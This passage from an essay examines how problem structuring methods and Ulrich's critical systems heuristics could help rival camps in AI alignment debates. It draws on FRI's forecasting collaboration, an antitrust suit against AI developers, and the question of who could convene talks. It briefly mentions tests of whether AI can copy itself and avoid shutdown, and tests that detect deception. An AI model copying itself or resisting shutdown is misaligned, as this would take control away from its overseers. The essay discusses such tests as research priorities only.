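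Kestin and Soares treat the audience's greater confidence as a sign that people had truly updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not he is right. The speaker was one of the study's two authors, and nobody gave a comparable talk for the other side. The study shows that an hour with one good advocate can sway people who are new to a subject, but it gives little reason to think the same would happen with people who have already taken sides.

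*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a very different event, a workshop on what responsible openness in AI would involve. Its organisers chose not to aim for consensus because they thought it would suppress conflicting interests and minority views. They wanted participants to frame the problem together without settling too early on one solution. The group produced an action plan and a list of open research questions.

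### Which of these count as problem structuring

People can use a PSM without calling it one. In 2014, Yearworth and White proposed a generic definition to help recognise such cases. In outline, it describes people trying to improve a messy real situation. They take different worldviews seriously, look at the situation as a system, and work on it interactively, adapting their approach as they learn. The definition doesn't require any particular diagram.

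| | Trying to improve a real situation | Takes rival worldviews seriously | Builds a shared picture of the whole | Participants can redefine the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's tournament | No | Partly | No | No |
| FRI's adversarial collaboration | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| MTAIR | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, but researchers built it | No |
| Harvard event | No | Briefly | No | No |
| Openness workshop | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

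The openness workshop comes closest, because it concerned a real problem that the participants helped define. But its subject was openness, so it provides little evidence about how people who fear an AI takeover would get on with people who find the idea fanciful.

MTAIR has the most elaborate model but involved the least participation. Its makers consulted experts and reviewed the literature, then built the model themselves, as traditional OR analysts do. The model covers debates about catastrophe, so it omits the main concern of a researcher who worries about police software, and the project held no session where she could have raised it.

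The adversarial collaboration is harder to classify. Participants proposed the cruxes, discussed them and revised them in rounds, and one participant got the organisers to ask about the next thousand years. These activities make up much of a PSM. But the participants had no decision to make, and the main question never changed.

### Two readings of the collaboration

On one reading, the collaboration shows that structured discussion doesn't change experts' minds. The participants had time, moderators, pay and a procedure designed to uncover why they disagreed. They came to understand most of each other's arguments, but their forecasts barely converged. On this reading, a two-day workshop with a causal map seems unlikely to do better.

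One reader of FRI's summary went further, saying that if an argument can't persuade people with a proven record of good forecasting, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. The reader added that AI safety researchers have a motive to believe the argument, since it makes their work extraordinarily important. Another reader had pointed out that anyone who expects a break with history has to rely on theory, because history can't supply examples. Both have a point, since the lack of precedents explains why the concerned group relied on theory but doesn't make its arguments more reliable.

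This reading relies on evidence from only 22 people. FRI chose them because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through one tournament without being persuaded. People with less settled views might have changed their minds more. Nine of the eleven sceptics were generalists, so most of the project was not a debate between rival AI experts. The project also had no comparison group that talked without moderators or cruxes, so nobody can say whether the structure helped a little, did nothing or got in the way.

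The other reading is that FRI tested something PSMs don't aim at, since it measured whether people changed their answer to a fixed question about the distant future. A PSM aims for an accommodation, so it would succeed if Yael and Blake kept their forecasts and agreed on what to do next, but nobody asked them to seek such an agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also observe that participants got little new evidence about AI from talking to one another, so perhaps they had no good reason to change their forecasts.

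The findings give some support to this reading. The groups agreed more when they answered a different question, which a participant had suggested. Both groups would also learn something from tests of whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, although they expected different results. A foundation could fund such tests with both groups' support before they agree about 2100.

But this reading can become an excuse, because some advocates of PSMs, such as Ackermann and Eden, expect a shared map to change people's minds in small steps. Eight weeks of discussion produced few such changes on the main question. That should count against their hope in the case of AI risk, even though the participants had no shared map. It also isn't enough to say that the collaboration measured the wrong thing. Nobody measured whether these 22 people could reach an accommodation, so the idea that they could have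 is only a guess.

The second reading describes more accurately what FRI tested, but the first is the better guide to what a facilitator can promise from a workshop. Promising the foundation's director that the takeover camp and its critics would leave with similar estimates of the danger would go against the best available evidence. It is not yet known whether they could leave with a budget they all accept. FRI could test this by bringing similar people together again and giving them real money to divide between research projects. Half would work with a facilitator and a shared map, and the other half would hold an ordinary meeting.

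## Who takes part, who decides and who is left out

If FRI ran that experiment, it would provide the money, choose the participants and be able to carry out what they agreed. Nobody is in that position in the wider alignment debate. AI developers compete with one another, and much of the evidence is confidential. People affected by AI systems are mostly absent when developers set research priorities. PSMs have worked best for groups that broadly shared a purpose and had a decision to make, so they may suit only some of the field's disputes.

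### Agreement, disagreement and coercion

In 1984, the systems researchers Mike Jackson and Paul Keys tried to end a feud between supporters of mathematical models and supporters of facilitated discussion. They argued that the two approaches suit different settings. Their framework had four boxes, which Jackson expanded to six in 1987 and nine in 2019, as Dwivedi and Midgley recount in *Festschrift for Mike Jackson*. The influential six-box version sorts problems by whether people find them simple or complex, and by how the participants relate to one another:

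| Setting | Relationship between participants | Methods said to suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary | They agree on what the problem is | Mathematical models and expert analysis |
| Pluralist | They disagree and can say so | Discussion methods, such as SSM |
| Coercive | Power hides their disagreement or keeps it from surfacing | Methods that challenge the dominant view |

Midgley and Rajagopalan explain in *Critical Systems Thinking, Systemic Intervention and Beyond* why critics doubt discussion methods in coercive settings. People who would suffer for speaking openly keep quiet, so the group works on the problem as the powerful describe it. The result supports the dominant view while appearing to have everyone's consent. John Mingers made a similar complaint about SSM in 1980. According to Lane and Jackson's *Only Connect!* (1994), he thought it lacked a political stance and would tend to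 support the status quo.

One project can include all three settings. Midgley and a colleague evaluated a computer training service for disabled people in three London boroughs. Everyone agreed that the service should count how many trainees found jobs, so descriptive statistics were enough for that. But several trainees would not criticise the teaching in public because they feared discrimination, and the trainers would not tell the governing board that they disagreed with its priorities. The evaluators raised these matters in their own reports. They also held a workshop for trainees without revealing who had attended. This worked partly because the board had the power to act on complaints and the trainers had to respect its authority.

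A workshop on alignment could be just as mixed. Engineers at one laboratory may agree that a model should stop inventing citations, while the foundation's three camps disagree openly about where $12 million should go. An outside researcher who relies on a developer for access to its models may withhold a serious criticism of that developer.

The framework is also weak when someone stays silent, as she did, because a facilitator who sees no disagreement may conclude that the setting is unitary and choose a method that never brings the criticism out. Midgley and Rajagopalan therefore recommend questioning the boundaries of every project before anyone decides what kind of setting it is. For an alignment workshop, the facilitator would hold confidential interviews before choosing a method, and would include people who are not on the convener's list. Jackson himself warned against treating the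 framework as a rule book.

### Ulrich's twelve questions

Werner Ulrich, a social scientist and philosopher, developed critical systems heuristics in the 1980s to help people question such boundaries. He starts from the idea that every plan is partial in two senses, because it considers only part of the situation and it serves some people better than others. His twelve questions fall into four groups, simplified here from the version that Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) give in *Critical Systems Heuristics*:

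| Group | Whose role? | What is at stake? | What is the main difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as improvement? |
| Power | Who decides? | What does the decision maker control? | What lies outside that control? |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | Which expertise is relevant? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | What chance do those people have to challenge the plan? | How can people reconcile different worldviews? |

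People answer each question twice, first for how things are and then for how they ought to be. The first nine questions concern the people involved in a plan, and the last three concern people the plan affects who have no part in it.

Midgley and another colleague used the questions in a city in northern England, where a service moved people with mental health problems out of police cells and prisons and into treatment. The service worked for most people who had committed minor offences and responded to medication. It failed people who had committed serious crimes, people whom medication did not help, and a few who reoffended in order to be locked up again. The evaluators asked professionals and people who had recently been in custody what services ought to exist. The two groups' answers differed only in minor ways, and the Home Office recommended wider use of the approach. Both groups presumably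 wanted ill people to receive treatment, so their agreement is weak evidence about rivals with different aims. The agreement also did not bring funding for the services they wanted.

Suppose the research directors of four AI developers meet to discuss priorities for safety research. A critic from outside the companies could ask them one question from each group:

| Question | How things are | How the critic thinks they ought to be |
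|---|---|---|
| What counts as improvement? | Models do better on the developers' own safety tests | Fewer people come to harm, including people who never chose to use the models |
| Who decides? | Each company's executives, who can ignore the meeting | A public body that can delay a release |
| Who counts as an expert? | The developers' own engineers | Outside testers and people who have dealt with the systems' mistakes, as well as engineers |
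| Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | The directors, if anyone | Representatives whom those people choose |

A research director might fill in the last column differently, arguing that executives ought to decide because they understand the models and are accountable for what they sell. The exercise doesn't show that she is wrong, but it helps her and the critic see that they disagree about who should have the power to delay a release. Otherwise, they might have treated their disagreement as one about test results.

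The answers also affect one another. If a representative of job applicants joins the meeting, she will probably ask how often hiring software rejects qualified people. The directors' test scores then look like a poor measure of improvement, although nobody has disputed their accuracy.

The question of representation is hardest for those who fear an AI takeover. Ulrich includes future generations among the people who need someone to argue their case, but they can't choose a representative, so anyone who speaks for them is self-appointed. One researcher might say they need a pause in AI development, and another that they need the cures AI could discover.

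Ulrich doesn't claim to resolve such conflicts. In *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022), he writes that no method could identify the "right" boundaries, and that the choice is a matter of legitimacy, which he would leave to democratic institutions. The limit is reasonable for a method, but it leaves the four directors with a problem, because no democratic institution has asked them to set priorities for anyone.

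### How far the questions reach

Few people use critical systems heuristics. Hutcheson, Morton and Blair (2023), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, found 111 documents on it in Scopus, compared with 1,250 on soft systems methodology. They reviewed 77 of the 111 and suggest that the complexity of the ideas puts people off. One student who had used the method's questions in interviews told Ulrich that they were wordy and inaccessible. Ulrich replied that a shortened version is enough for most people once they understand the intent. A practitioners' workshop, SCiO's *Critical System Heuristics (CSH)* (2025), did, however, apply the questions to a software company's contact centre that was adopting AI, and asked who was missing from the conversation.

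Whether the method can deal with coercion depends partly on how coercion is defined. Ulrich defines it as "structural conditions that create an asymmetry of discursive chances", meaning that some people have a better chance of making themselves heard. Hutcheson and colleagues observe that almost any management problem is coercive to some degree by that definition. Midgley defines coercion as the closure of debate, and points out that Ulrich's questions need a debate to work, so they are of no use once the powerful refuse to talk. He would add campaigning and political action to the methods available.

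Kathy Luckett's study of quality assurance in South African universities falls between these positions. She used the questions, and her findings influenced the final policy, but she was cautious about how far the method had dealt with power and control. AI developers might similarly adopt a critic's wording at a meeting and leave the decisions with the same executives.

### Pressing the powerful or settling with them

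In *Accommodation and critique*, Smith and Midgley describe a dilemma over how hard a critic should push. If researchers put criticism first, the people who would have to make the changes may withdraw, and then nothing happens. Putting accommodation first will probably produce some change, but it may be very modest because the most conservative participants have to accept it.

A group of Venezuelan systems thinkers led by Ramsés Fuenmayor rejected accommodation. Fuenmayor argued that in an accommodation, anyone who wants radical change will have to yield to more powerful people who take the existing order for granted. Jackson replied that this position prevents action, because when people disagree and nobody may force the others, they can act only by reaching an accommodation. Robert Flood added that the Venezuelans' analyses left out the views of the people they concerned, who might prefer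 the existing order to the critics' alternative.

Jackson's reply is convincing if the choice is between a small improvement and none. It is weaker if the small improvement makes a larger one less likely, for example if a government drops a planned law once companies agree to a voluntary code.

Smith and Midgley want to keep criticism and accommodation in tension, an idea they take from the philosopher Gillian Rose. This doesn't tell the critic what to ask for on a particular day. A rough calculation helps to show what the decision depends on. Suppose she can make one demand, and the developers will walk out if they dislike it:

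| Demand | Value to the critic | Chance that developers accept | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of safety tests | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Let outsiders test unreleased models | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Let a public body halt a release | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

With these invented numbers, she should ask for outside testing. But if a campaign made a strict law likely, the developers might prefer to negotiate, and their chance of accepting the third demand might rise to 30 per cent. That demand would then have an expected value of 3, the highest of the three. Criticism from outside the talks can therefore make a better accommodation possible within them, so the critic who takes part and the campaigner who refuses to attend may be helping each other.

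Ulrich says that if planners refuse to listen, the people affected may use "polemic" to embarrass them into a discussion. This works only if the planners can be embarrassed, and a company may prefer a bad headline to a delayed product.

### Rivals who may not be free to agree

No one person or organisation can tell the whole alignment field what to work on, whereas a head teacher can try out a new drop-off scheme and the foundation's director can sign a grant. Developers who agree on a priority in a workshop can drop it straight afterwards, and those who stay away haven't agreed to it at all.

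Competition makes this worse. Suppose a developer gains 3 points if it and its only rival both slow down, 1 if neither does, 4 if it alone keeps going and 0 if it alone slows down. By keeping going, it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. The rival reasons the same way, so both keep going and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A shared map could help them see this, but they would still need a way to rely on each other's promises.

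On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to cooperate on slowing down in favour of safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports for the Associated Press that the subscribers consider this an unlawful agreement among competitors that would reduce the value of what they pay for. They trace it to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called for government support.

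These are allegations, but they matter to anyone planning a workshop, because the aim of a PSM is often an agreement. The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules.

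A workshop could try to stay within those limits. The developers could map their disagreements and then decide separately what to do, but they would lose the assurance that makes slowing down attractive. They could draft a joint request for regulation, which would bind every developer if the government granted it. Or they could discuss which tests detect deception without discussing release dates. That seems further from the conduct in the complaint, although only a competition lawyer could say whether it is safe. The facilitator would also need legal advice about the map, since a detailed record of what rivals said and agreed could become evidence.

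Amodei had foreseen the difficulty. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated such talks or at least enabled them, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Guidance from regulators would offer weaker protection than a waiver, because a court could still disagree with it.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, gave a second reason for the suit, unrelated to subscription prices. He warned against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. His warning is close to Ulrich's question about people who are affected but not involved. In this case some of those people sued, but chatbot subscribers are only one such group. A resident of a heavily policed district might care little about the value of a subscription, and someone who fears an AI takeover might welcome the agreement that the plaintiffs want to stop.

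Confidentiality is another obstacle, because developers know most about their unreleased models and have commercial and security reasons not to share what they know. If a critic at the workshop claims that a safety method fails on such a model, only the developer can check the claim, and it may be unwilling to share the result.

### Who could call the meeting

Engineering X's *Governance of Complex Systems* (2024) reports on a discussion among 27 leaders from nine countries about the safety of complex systems such as infrastructure. It identifies a shortage of "system conveners", organisations that bring governments, businesses and charities together across their usual boundaries. Engineering X, which the Royal Academy of Engineering helps to run, would like to be one itself, so it has an interest in finding a shortage. But the alignment field does seem to have one. Four kinds of organisation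 could try to fill it:

| Convener | Authority | Access to confidential evidence | Likely trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Over its own grants | Little, unless developers cooperate | Applicants have reason to please it |
| Government institute | Some, if regulators or ministers listen to it | Potentially good, under secrecy rules | Depends on its independence from ministers and companies |
| Conference | None over those who attend | Little beyond published work | Fairly broad among researchers, less so among outsiders |
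| One laboratory | Over its own models and staff | Excellent for its own models, poor for its rivals' | Low among rivals and critics |

A funder is the best choice to convene a discussion of how to spend its own money. It has a real decision to put to the participants and can pay for people to attend who otherwise couldn't spare the time. People who want its grants are unlikely to criticize its views frankly, so it would do well to have someone else conduct the interviews and keep them anonymous.

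A government institute has the strongest case for running talks between competing developers. It could examine confidential test results and tell the group only what it needs to know, for example that a method failed on two of five unreleased models. The participants would have to trust the institute's summary. A government that wants its country's companies to win might also discourage the institute from discussing a slowdown. The institute's presence would not by itself protect the companies legally, so they would still need guidance from the competition authorities.

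Conferences attract people who would refuse an invitation from a company or a ministry. Conferences also suit the early work of finding out what people mean by "alignment" and which beliefs divide them. But nobody there has to act on the result, and non-researchers rarely attend.

An AI laboratory could sensibly hold a workshop on its own testing or release policy, since its executives can change both. But it would be a poor host for a discussion of the whole field's priorities, because rivals and critics would suspect its motives. Professional bodies suspected Barabba's motives in the same way when he was at the Census Bureau.

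The workshop's convener could let a small committee drawn from different camps choose the participants, and publish the names of organisations that declined. Midgley, in *The Systemic Intervention Approach*, also recommends separate, confidential sessions for people whom others tend to disregard. In an alignment workshop, residents of a heavily policed district could work out their own view before meeting the engineers, but the convener would still have to make sure someone listened to it.

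### The danger of a show of consultation

Some critics would refuse to take part at all. A developer that has already chosen a release date can hold a workshop and still release the model on that date, and the participants' names then make the decision look like a joint one. Midgley reports a subtler version of this objection, that extensive participation inside an organisation can give people the impression of radical change while every solution they develop takes the wider distribution of power for granted. For instance, the workshop might improve a developer's safety tests without anyone asking whether the developer should build the model.

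Defenders of workshops can reply that unstructured disputes also favour the powerful. A large company can pay for lobbyists, publish its own research and choose which outsiders see its models. At an ordinary meeting, its chief executive will probably speak for longer than a tenant whom the police stopped because of a faulty prediction. A facilitator can give the tenant equal time and put her objection on the map, where the others have to deal with it. Ulrich himself thinks that people in real discussions usually have unequal chances to be heard, so a group that put off talking until everyone was equal would wait indefinitely.

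The reply is a good reason to prefer a structured meeting to an unstructured one when a decision is still open. If the decision has already been made, better facilitation only makes the consultation more convincing. People invited therefore need to know what could still change. The convener could tell them beforehand which decisions are open, who will make them, and by when that person will answer the group's proposals in writing. It could also promise to publish dissenting views alongside any agreement.

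The foundation's director could meet these conditions, because the $12 million is unspent and the director signs the grants. A developer could meet them for a test it has not yet designed, but probably not for a model it has already promised to investors. A critic who learned that only the wording of the announcement was still undecided could decline to take part, explain why in public and spend the day talking to legislators instead.
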